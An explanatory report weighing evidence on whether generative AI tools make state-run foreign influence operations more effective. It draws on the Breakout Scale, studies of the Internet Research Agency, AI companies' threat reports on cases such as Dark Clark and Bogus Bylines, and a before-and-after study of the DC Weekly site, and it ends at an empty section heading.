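# Do AI tools make state-run foreign influence operations more effective?

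## How influence operations work, and what was known before AI was widely used

An influence operation is an organised, deceptive attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run such operations abroad to help a candidate, weaken support for a war, discredit a critic or make a rival country's politics more bitter. Some use their intelligence services or state media, while others pay commercial firms, a practice researchers call influence for hire. Western investigators write mostly about Russia, China and Iran, but democracies run campaigns too. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes the Pentagon's.

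Many of these operations now use generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The kind that comes up most often is the large language model, which produces text and runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is harder to establish whether AI has made the campaigns more effective than whether operators use it. For a long time, AI companies that caught such operations found that few real people had seen them. Then in October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rated one operation five on a six-point scale of impact. The meaning of that rating depends on what the scale measures and how well these campaigns worked when people wrote every post by hand.

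### The stages of an operation

Planners of an influence operation first choose a target country, an audience within it and a message to promote. This used to require people who knew the language and the local disputes. A chatbot can now supply some of that knowledge. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the US Senate intelligence committee, as saying that AI tools can help foreign actors plan operations and identify audiences. According to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

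Operators then produce the content, which includes articles, posts, comments, pictures and videos. The gain from AI is easiest to see at this stage. A language model can write fluent English for a Russian speaker in seconds, and DiResta mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, an arm of Russian state media, who used Claude to produce articles in bulk. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Puppets or partners?* that older campaigns had to trade volume against stealth, because posting in bulk meant working from templates, and platforms could automatically detect the identical wording. A language model can phrase one message in thousands of different ways at almost no extra cost.

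Operators publish the content through fake personas, invented people who often have an AI-made photo and biography, and sometimes through invented organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute. The institute had papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to be on it.

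Most operations struggle at the distribution stage. The operators' accounts post, comment and repost one another. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls it "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" when networks of accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. Operators also buy advertisements, pay influencers and pitch stories to journalists. AI can run accounts and answer replies, but it can't make people follow them. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel deployed hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents opened fake accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated the messaging. US officials said AI had handled every stage, and the campaigns were crude. A few weeks later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI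 Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous "swarms" conducting influence operations at scale. The two reports are consistent if a few hundred clumsy agents fall short of "at scale", which seems a fair reading.

An operation that lacks followers can reach other people's through what Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda. A central app sends each supporter a caption that AI has written in that person's style, and the supporter posts it to friends who know and trust them. Several firms already market tools of this kind. Most of what outsiders know about these tools comes from sales material, leaked documents and a few journalistic investigations, and it is more about what they can do than what they have achieved.

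Last, operators report to whoever pays them. They can't easily measure beliefs in a foreign country, so they count posts, views and screenshots of headlines. Nobody involved in this reporting gains by admitting that the articles went unread, and a contractor who wants a renewal has reason to take credit for events that would have happened anyway. The political scientist Thomas Rid studied leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, and concluded in his 2024 essay *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* that the firm had misled its Kremlin clients about how well it was doing. AI can help at this stage too, by making reports easier to produce and more impressive. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), which covers one Russian and one Iranian operation, has a section on internal reporting for each. An operator's own figures are therefore poor evidence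 of success, even when investigators obtain them from inside the operation.

### Output, reach and persuasion

"More effective" can mean at least three things. Output is how much material an operation produces for a given effort. Reach is how many real people see that material. Persuasion is how much it changes what they believe or do.

Gains in output don't automatically lead to more reach, or gains in reach to more persuasion. The fake institute produced plenty of content, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that its posts got little reach. The Pentagon's recent campaigns bought advertisements and reached millions, so a shortage of text was not what had held them back. According to DiResta, those ads also drew Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts, and appeals to Grok, the chatbot built into X, which suggests that some viewers were suspicious.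 Even people who like a message may have already agreed with it, in which case the operation has found supporters without changing their minds.

Persuasion is much the hardest of these to measure. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) sets a strict test, comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. Views and shares count only to the extent that they help estimate that difference. Few studies come close to meeting this test. The Carnegie Endowment's *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, a review of the field, called the research on effects limited and scattered. Judging AI's contribution also requires comparing an operation that used AI with the same operation run by human writers, because an AI-assisted campaign that succeeds might have succeeded without AI.

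### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely run such comparisons, so they rely on what they can observe. They usually use the Breakout Scale, which sorts operations by how far their content travels beyond the place where it began. Ben Nimmo, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika and later at Meta and OpenAI, proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020).

| Category | How far the content has spread |
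|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media: mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence |

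An operation that spreads a forged letter from a defence minister, for example, is in Category One while the letter circulates only within a single Telegram group. It moves to Category Two if the same members copy the letter to X and Facebook, and to Three if unconnected groups on several platforms pick it up. It reaches Four if a newspaper prints the letter as genuine, Five if a candidate reads it out at a rally, and Six if a parliament opens an inquiry because of it.

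The Breakout Scale is quick to use, and two investigators looking at the same posts should reach roughly the same rating, because it doesn't measure persuasion. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* says the scale's appeal is that analysts can gauge impact without having to measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. The categories record who passed the content on and where, but not how many people saw it, so the scale doesn't quite measure reach either. A single careless repost by a famous politician is enough for Category Five, and a call for violence is enough for Category Six, whether or not anyone heeds it. A rating also doesn't show which tools the operators used or whether those tools made a difference.

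*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) also points out in its abstract that the scale fits campaigns that seek to go viral but is poorly suited to those that build relationships within a community. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had raised the same problem in April 2025 after finding a commercial operation that ran fake personas for clients. For example, a persona that spends a year befriending forty local activists could have considerable influence and still be rated Category One.

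### What studies of the Internet Research Agency found

The best evidence on persuasion from before generative AI concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, whose staff posed as Americans on social media. The operation was expensive and labour-intensive, with fluent writers and a large following, so it gives some idea of how persuasive good human-made content can be.

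*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as foreign operations. This let them check whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines had changed their minds more.

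Scaling up from their sample, Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one post from the agency in their timelines in the eight months before the vote, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about 4 of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none. The posts went mainly to people who were already convinced, since strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

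The study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, their general ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. Because a weak study can miss a real effect, the researchers also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. They estimated the change in the vote at 0.18 percentage points away from Donald Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. That interval applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. Across all adults, its upper end would be less than 0.2 points in Trump's favour, well below the 0.77 points by which he won Wisconsin, a state Hillary Clinton needed.

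An earlier study reached a similar result with less data. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, used two surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week, one in October 2017 and one in November. Twitter supplied the identities of 4,256 of the agency's accounts, which showed who had interacted with them. The study tracked six outcomes:

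- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- how they would feel about having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten policy statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- how one-sided those accounts were

None of the six measures changed. The people most likely to interact with the trolls were already in strong echo chambers, and even for them, interactions with trolls made up on average 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

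This second result deserves less weight than people often give it. In the main analysis, only 44 people had their first contact with the agency between the two surveys, against 1,106 who had none. A plain comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of around 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Bail and colleagues also extended the window to February 2016 through April 2018, which gave them 213 people with such contact, and still found no effect, but they had only one question about ideology for that period. Some evidence points the other way. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper in which Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's bots contacted them. The working paper describes this finding as correlational.

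Both studies looked at ordinary users on one platform, but an operation can reach the public in other ways. In 2016 Russian military intelligence also stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Clinton's campaign chairman and had them published. Voters heard about the emails on television and in newspapers, so the operation could have affected even people who had no Russian posts in their timelines. In her book *Cyberwar* (2018) the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued that this press coverage probably helped Trump. Eady and colleagues say that their results do not cover hacking or other platforms.

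Operators can also change what people talk about without changing what they think, and Bail and colleagues listed this among the things they had been unable to measure. Researchers at Clemson University have since tried to measure it for Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories, plants them online and uses influencers to carry them into communities that want to believe them. Two of the researchers, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, explained the method to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The Clemson team studied 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Each story had a telltale word. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the Russians did, so the team could attribute a jump in posts containing both names to the hoax. In the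 week after its launch, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X.

The 8% figure is striking, and it is a reason not to read the older null results as proof that these campaigns do nothing. But it is a share of posts, and a keyword count doesn't separate people who believed the story from those who mocked it or from influencers the operation had recruited. Linvill suggests that a changed conversation can sway policymakers, who mistake it for public opinion. That is plausible, but the 8% figure doesn't test it. The study does show how much depends on getting a story into circulation through people who already have an audience.

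### Cheap text or scarce attention

So what should better writing tools add? Researchers started arguing about this well before the tools were good.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate fake content for social media. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

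In January 2023, Josh Goldstein and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published the fullest statement of the worry, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. According to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, they expected AI to change who runs influence operations, how the operations behave and what they publish. Lower costs would bring in more actors and more firms for hire. Automation would let campaigns grow and make new tactics possible, such as chatbots that argue with targets one at a time. The text would read more like a native speaker's and repeat itself less, making it more convincing and harder to detect.

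Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier responded later that year in *Misinformation reloaded?*, an essay in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They argued that anyone who wanted false content could already find more than they could read, and that most people don't want it, with a small, highly partisan minority consuming most of it. In their view, attention and demand limit the reach of false content, so producing more would change little. They also doubted that better quality would matter much, since forgers already had photo-editing software and often did well with a real picture and a false caption. They saw only weak evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive, and noted that a tailored message still has to reach its target.

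The Twitter studies support the argument made by Simon and his co-authors. The Internet Research Agency had capable human writers, but its posts were few compared with ordinary news and reached mostly people who already agreed with them. Better prose would have fixed neither problem. But the argument is weaker on detection. If varied wording lets a network of accounts avoid detection for two years instead of two months, the accounts have time to gather real followers, and cheap text will have increased the network's reach. No troll farm could afford one-to-one conversations with millions of people, so the record from 2016 is also little evidence about their effect.

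Each side has since adjusted a little. Simon and Altay returned to the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after a year of major elections in which the feared flood of AI fakes did not visibly decide results. They still judged the alarm overblown, though the "(Yet)" leaves room for them to change their minds. DiResta, a co-author of Goldstein's in 2023, wrote in October 2026 that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues focus more on the future, because the components needed for autonomous campaigns are improving fast and getting easier to obtain. Hardly anyone now disputes that AI increases output, but the two sides still disagree about its effect on reach and persuasion.

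In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2024, 57% of American adults were extremely or very concerned that people or organisations would use AI to spread fake or misleading information about the presidential candidates. In an Elon University poll that spring, 73% thought it likely that someone would use AI to influence the election's outcome by manipulating social media, for example with fake accounts or bots. These polls measured worry rather than the effects of any operation, which respondents had no way of knowing. Most had probably never knowingly encountered an operation. But the worry itself may help the operators. Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's 2016 social media campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust their own elections.

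## What AI companies and platforms have found in live operations

AI companies can see what an operator typed into a chatbot, which outside researchers can almost never see. Social media platforms can see which accounts posted the chatbot's output and how many followers they have. Both publish reports on the operations they catch, and these reports are the main evidence on how real campaigns have used AI.

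### Early findings

OpenAI's first full report, in May 2024, described five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments, translate articles and invent biographies for fake accounts, and all five operations mixed AI text with human work. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that OpenAI rated none of them above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI increased volume and improved translation but didn't solve the main problem of getting content in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

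Other reports that year had similar findings. In August, Meta judged that generative AI had given operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". In October, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January and had seen no sign that AI had helped any of them build a viral audience.

Google and Microsoft have mostly counted activity. Google removed nearly 11,000 YouTube channels and other accounts tied to state propaganda in the second quarter of 2025, more than 7,700 of them linked to China. In February 2026, its threat intelligence group reported that operators were using Gemini for research, drafting and translation, but it had seen no successful automation or breakthrough in their capabilities. Microsoft's threat analysts found more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, more than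 twice the July 2024 number and more than ten times the July 2023 number. These figures measure output, and some of the growth may come from analysts looking harder.

### AI in every network

Two years after its "incremental" verdict, Meta found some form of generative AI in every influence network described in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). A year earlier, only the best-resourced operators had used AI to make content, and only occasionally. Operators now gave a single fake persona an AI-made photo, a biography, articles and videos of the same invented face talking to the camera. Some had automated much of their writing and posting. AI video had also become good enough for state-linked groups and firms for hire to use routinely.

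One of these networks tried to help the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. Meta attributed it to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. In the network's videos, each persona's face matched its profile photo, which would once have taken a lot of manual work. About 9,600 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and about 10,400 its Instagram accounts. That is a real achievement if most were Armenian voters, but Meta doesn't say how many were, and the network also targeted Armenians in Germany, France and the United States.

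The amount of AI in a network is a poor guide to the size of its following, as five of Meta's cases show.

| Network | Notable method | Advertising | Facebook Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, fake research institute | Complete AI personas with video | $6,400 | 200 | 200 |
| Russia, Armenian election | AI video of consistent personas | No figure | 9,600 | 10,400 |
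| Ukraine and Bulgaria | AI-written articles on fake news sites | No figure | No figure | 500 |
| Israel, influence for hire | Automated AI comments to boost its main accounts | $100 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | Patriotic, non-political ads first, political posts later | $21,400 | 184,200 | 5,400 |

The French and Spanish network, which targeted France and several African countries, got most of its followers through an old method, buying advertisements that people liked and then putting politics into their feeds. AI is more likely to have increased the reach of the Israeli network, because its automated comments were meant to make posts look popular so that Facebook and Instagram would show them to more people. But Meta gives no estimate of how many extra people saw the posts, and some of the followers may have been fake.

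The network with the most complete personas promoted the International Burke Institute, an invented research body that used the names of real experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced the promotion to ChatGPT accounts in Russia. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from genuine academic work. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank.

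According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*, OpenAI said the operation used its models to write posts and comments in several languages to send readers to the fake think tank's site, but not to produce the think tank's reports. Most of those posts got few views, though related Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three.

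Doppelganger is an even clearer case of plentiful output with hardly any audience. Meta first exposed this Russian campaign, known for its copies of real news websites, in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, the contractor that Rid found had misled its clients. Since late 2024, Doppelganger has flooded Meta's platforms with crude advertisements, usually a line of text over a picture, and Meta says it blocks most of them before anyone sees them. The advertisements stopped for more than a month in early 2026, then returned in March with Hungary's election as a new target. Meanwhile, the people behind Doppelganger set up smaller campaigns with more varied material, including one aimed at the European Union and Ukraine that had about 1,300 followers on its Facebook Pages.

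Meta concludes that its detection still works because it looks for suspicious behaviour and technical traces, which better writing doesn't hide. If platforms rarely rely on repeated wording to catch networks, varying the text with AI would do less to help those networks survive longer. But Meta can only report on the networks it found, and it discovered the Burke accounts after OpenAI passed on information, not through its own systems alone. The French and Spanish network had also built its six-figure following before Meta removed it.

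### Audiences that already existed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations involving, among others, Russian and Iranian state bodies, officials of the United Arab Emirates, commercial firms and an Iranian opposition group in exile. Anthropic rated one operation Category One, three Category Two, three Category Three and one Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, in which Russian state-media staff used Claude to write and edit. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

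Two of the nine make a useful comparison. In the first, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. It often rewrote one real story with opposite political slants for different readers. About 70 matching X accounts shared the articles, and more than 250 fake commenters joined in. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work, but the network is still a good test of what volume alone can do. It stayed in Category Two, with no sign that the articles had spread beyond the network's own accounts.

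The second operation was much smaller and reached Category Four. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force, created and funded the station in 2017. Telegram channels and local news outlets also spread the material. The operator also used Claude to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, score journalists' work, and recommend whom to dismiss.

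Using Claude may have let one coordinator supply and manage a daily news operation, but it doesn't account for the station's audience, since the station had been on the air for years before Claude existed. Anthropic found the same pattern across its cases, where content had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed it by radio or television. Even then, Anthropic could trace only fragments, matching one piece of Claude's text to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and another to a script that was broadcast. It couldn't tell what share of the outlets' output had involved Claude.

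The exiled opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, which would have been hard to do without AI. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI. This operation was not state-run, but a government could use the same method. Anthropic rated it Category Two on the Breakout Scale, but the scale is a poor fit for personal contact of this kind. There is no evidence on whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

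### Switching between models

If one chatbot refuses an operator's request, the operator can try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who worked on what the user called "cyber special operations". In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

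An earlier Russian operation, described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), used ChatGPT for some of its content and other companies' AI for videos on YouTube. So a company that refuses a request may protect its own product without stopping the campaign. And if a company sees an operator using its product only for paperwork, it can't conclude that the operator used no AI for propaganda.

### Dark Clark

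This problem matters a great deal for the most prominent case so far, a Russian operation that OpenAI named Dark Clark. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to the operation, and rated it Category Five, higher than any it had disrupted before. Some press coverage treated the announcement as evidence of what AI can do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) called it the latest illustration of how easily states can exploit AI tools for sophisticated propaganda.

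Operators working from Russia targeted Latin America. They wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there and also meddled in domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

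OpenAI based the Category Five rating on a hoax in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools complied and sent back photographs, according to the operators, and a Peruvian outlet reported on one event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. The politician's response made Dark Clark the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had come across, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

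The hoax worked because schools trusted an official-looking email and Poles already had strong feelings about Bandera. ChatGPT could have helped with the Spanish, but so could a translator. One politician's reaction was then enough to reach Category Five.

Dark Clark's other large project relied even more on people. Its front organisation, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators used a fake persona called Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct local researchers. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. OpenAI believes the staff did not know they were working for Russians. According to NPR, OpenAI compared the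 project to a Russian operation from 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, that posed as an independent news outlet.

The best evidence that AI helped Dark Clark reach people comes from its forgeries. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. One fake recording had the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, which came out during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* that the government issued a denial.

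The Bolivian recording had probably spread well beyond the operators' own accounts, because governments rarely deny rumours that nobody has heard. AI contributed somewhat to that spread if it made the forgery faster to produce or more convincing. But an actor could have played the water company employee, and the protests gave people a reason to believe the recording. The denial also doesn't show how many people believed it.

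OpenAI thought Dark Clark and the Iranian operation it exposed the same day "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. That seems right, based on what OpenAI could see. By making paperwork easier, AI may also have given the operators more time for hoaxes, though that benefit would be almost impossible to measure. They may also have produced other material with tools that OpenAI doesn't run.

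The operators' reports call for even more caution. OpenAI found that they exaggerated successes and took credit for things they had no part in. For example, they claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked that story to Politology, an influence network that grew out of the organisation of Wagner's late founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. Leaked documents indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service has since taken over the network. Anthropic also linked the man in Bangui to Politology, but OpenAI couldn't establish that Politology ran Dark Clark and did not name a specific Russian government agency. OpenAI independently checked the Peruvian and Polish articles, so the evidence in the Peru case is much stronger than an operator's own claim.

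### Bogus Bylines

AI was more central to the Iranian operation, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four. It thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire but did not identify the client.

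The audience was probably smaller than the rating suggests. Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also used ChatGPT to mass-produce social media comments in English and Persian, which got little attention. One of the outlets was the American site Daily Kos, but the persona posted in its community section, where anyone can publish without staff review. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a more serious case. NBC News counted at least 21 articles there by four of the fake authors.

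Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for these operators because it gave them prose that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have found that much harder a few years ago. Of all the ways the company reports suggest AI could extend an operation's reach, this is the most plausible, because editors can turn away articles whose poor English reveals a foreign writer, and a language model fixes the English.

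Still, operators had placed articles like these without such tools. In July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, the Daily Beast exposed a network of at least 19 fake commentators on the Middle East who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications. Bogus Bylines placed about as many articles, in fewer outlets. The comparison is rough because the two campaigns had different operators and resources. It suggests that AI has made the tactic available to operators with weaker English, but there is less reason to think it has increased what a skilled team can do.

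OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles, which Latin American news sites then published. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, described a later operation in which a ChatGPT user wrote commentary on African geopolitics under the name of an invented scholar with fake credentials and books. The user sometimes prompted in Russian.

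### What the companies can't see

Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI and Anthropic can see the text operators generate with their models but lose track of it once it is published, so they search the open internet for traces. Meta sees accounts and audiences on its own platforms but usually can't tell which model produced a post. Operators can also download open models and run them on their own computers, where AI companies can't monitor them. A careful state agency has good reason to do this, so company reports may over-represent careless operators. Even when a company has the prompts, it can be hard to judge the user's intent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that many requests, such as translating a text or building a website, look the same whether the user is a propagandist or a shopkeeper.

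The selection of cases can bias the findings in either direction. Companies don't publish everything they catch, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which probably makes the average operation look more impressive than it is. But the published cases also leave out successful operations that nobody has detected. Early bans also keep ratings low. Anthropic says it stopped the 8,913-article network before it could build an audience, so the network's small reach may partly reflect when Anthropic acted.

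For the same reasons, the rise in OpenAI's highest rating from Category Two in May 2024 to Category Five in October 2026 is weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI examined more operations over those years, and a single hoax that happened to spread was enough to raise the maximum. To show that AI-assisted operations were reaching more people, the companies would need to rate a representative sample each year, along with similar operations that used no AI. None of them has published such a comparison.

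The companies also have a stake in what they report. A finding that operators used AI but reached almost nobody makes the product look less dangerous and the company look vigilant. Meta is assessing its own defences when it says that detection still works. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described Chinese accounts that tried to sway American arguments about AI, with OpenAI among the targets. The report found no meaningful breakout, but it was still useful to OpenAI, which has a large stake in those arguments. None of this means that the findings are false. Outsiders can check many of the published accounts and articles, but not the prompts or the cases that a company chose to leave out. The Category Five rating is easier to trust because OpenAI had little to gain from announcing that ChatGPT users had run the widest-reaching operation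 it had ever found.

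## What governments and independent investigators have found

AI companies usually notice an operation only once it is using their tools, so they have no earlier period to compare it with. Researchers at Clemson University found a Russian operation that allowed this comparison, because it had switched to AI partway through and its website still held nearly all its articles from before and after the switch.

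### DC Weekly before and after AI

The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It took most of its articles from other publications, and the operators planted more than a dozen false stories among them, largely about corruption in Ukraine.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles that other outlets had published the same day. One article from the first day of the change carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other notes, which the operators had forgotten to delete, showed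 that they had told the model to favour Republicans and to be cynical about NATO. They also had it score articles for importance, presumably to choose which to rewrite.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier pre-AI period | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average topic entropy | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
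| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used its busier earlier period as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. The size of the increase is still surprising, because copying and pasting articles already took almost no effort. The most likely explanation is that the operators had been short of articles with the right slant, which few sites published. A language model could add the slant to a Fox News story or translate a story from Russian state media.

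Entropy measures how evenly an article is spread across topics. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the share *p* of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics, then summed −*p* log *p* over the topics. The score is zero for an article about a single topic and higher for one that mixes several. Wack and colleagues interpreted the increase as a sign that the site covered a wider range of subjects. But they averaged the scores of individual articles, and that average could also rise if each article mixed more topics while the site as a whole covered the same subjects. The change in sources is more direct evidence of a wider range.

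The last four rows of the table come from a separate test, in which another model scored articles from June and October on whether they fitted each description. Guns and crime came up more often even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They couldn't tell whether the operators intended this or it was a side effect of using new sources.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten articles from each period. Readers rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers of older and newer articles found the site about equally credible.

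AI helped the operators produce more articles, in original wording and with the slant they wanted, with no clear loss of quality. That is a real gain in output, especially since writers at established outlets wrote the older articles. But the AI versions were no more persuasive than the text they replaced.

The study did not measure DC Weekly's audience. Researchers gave participants the articles, and nobody knows how many Americans would have found the site on their own. Other things may also have changed around the time the operators adopted AI. For example, Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks later, which gave news sites more to publish.

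Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated a DC Weekly story claiming that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The operators had crafted that story carefully, while the AI-written articles around it probably served to make the site look like a working news outlet to anyone who followed the link. Those articles may have helped, but the study can't show how many people would have doubted the yacht story without them.

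### CopyCop's filler and its hoaxes

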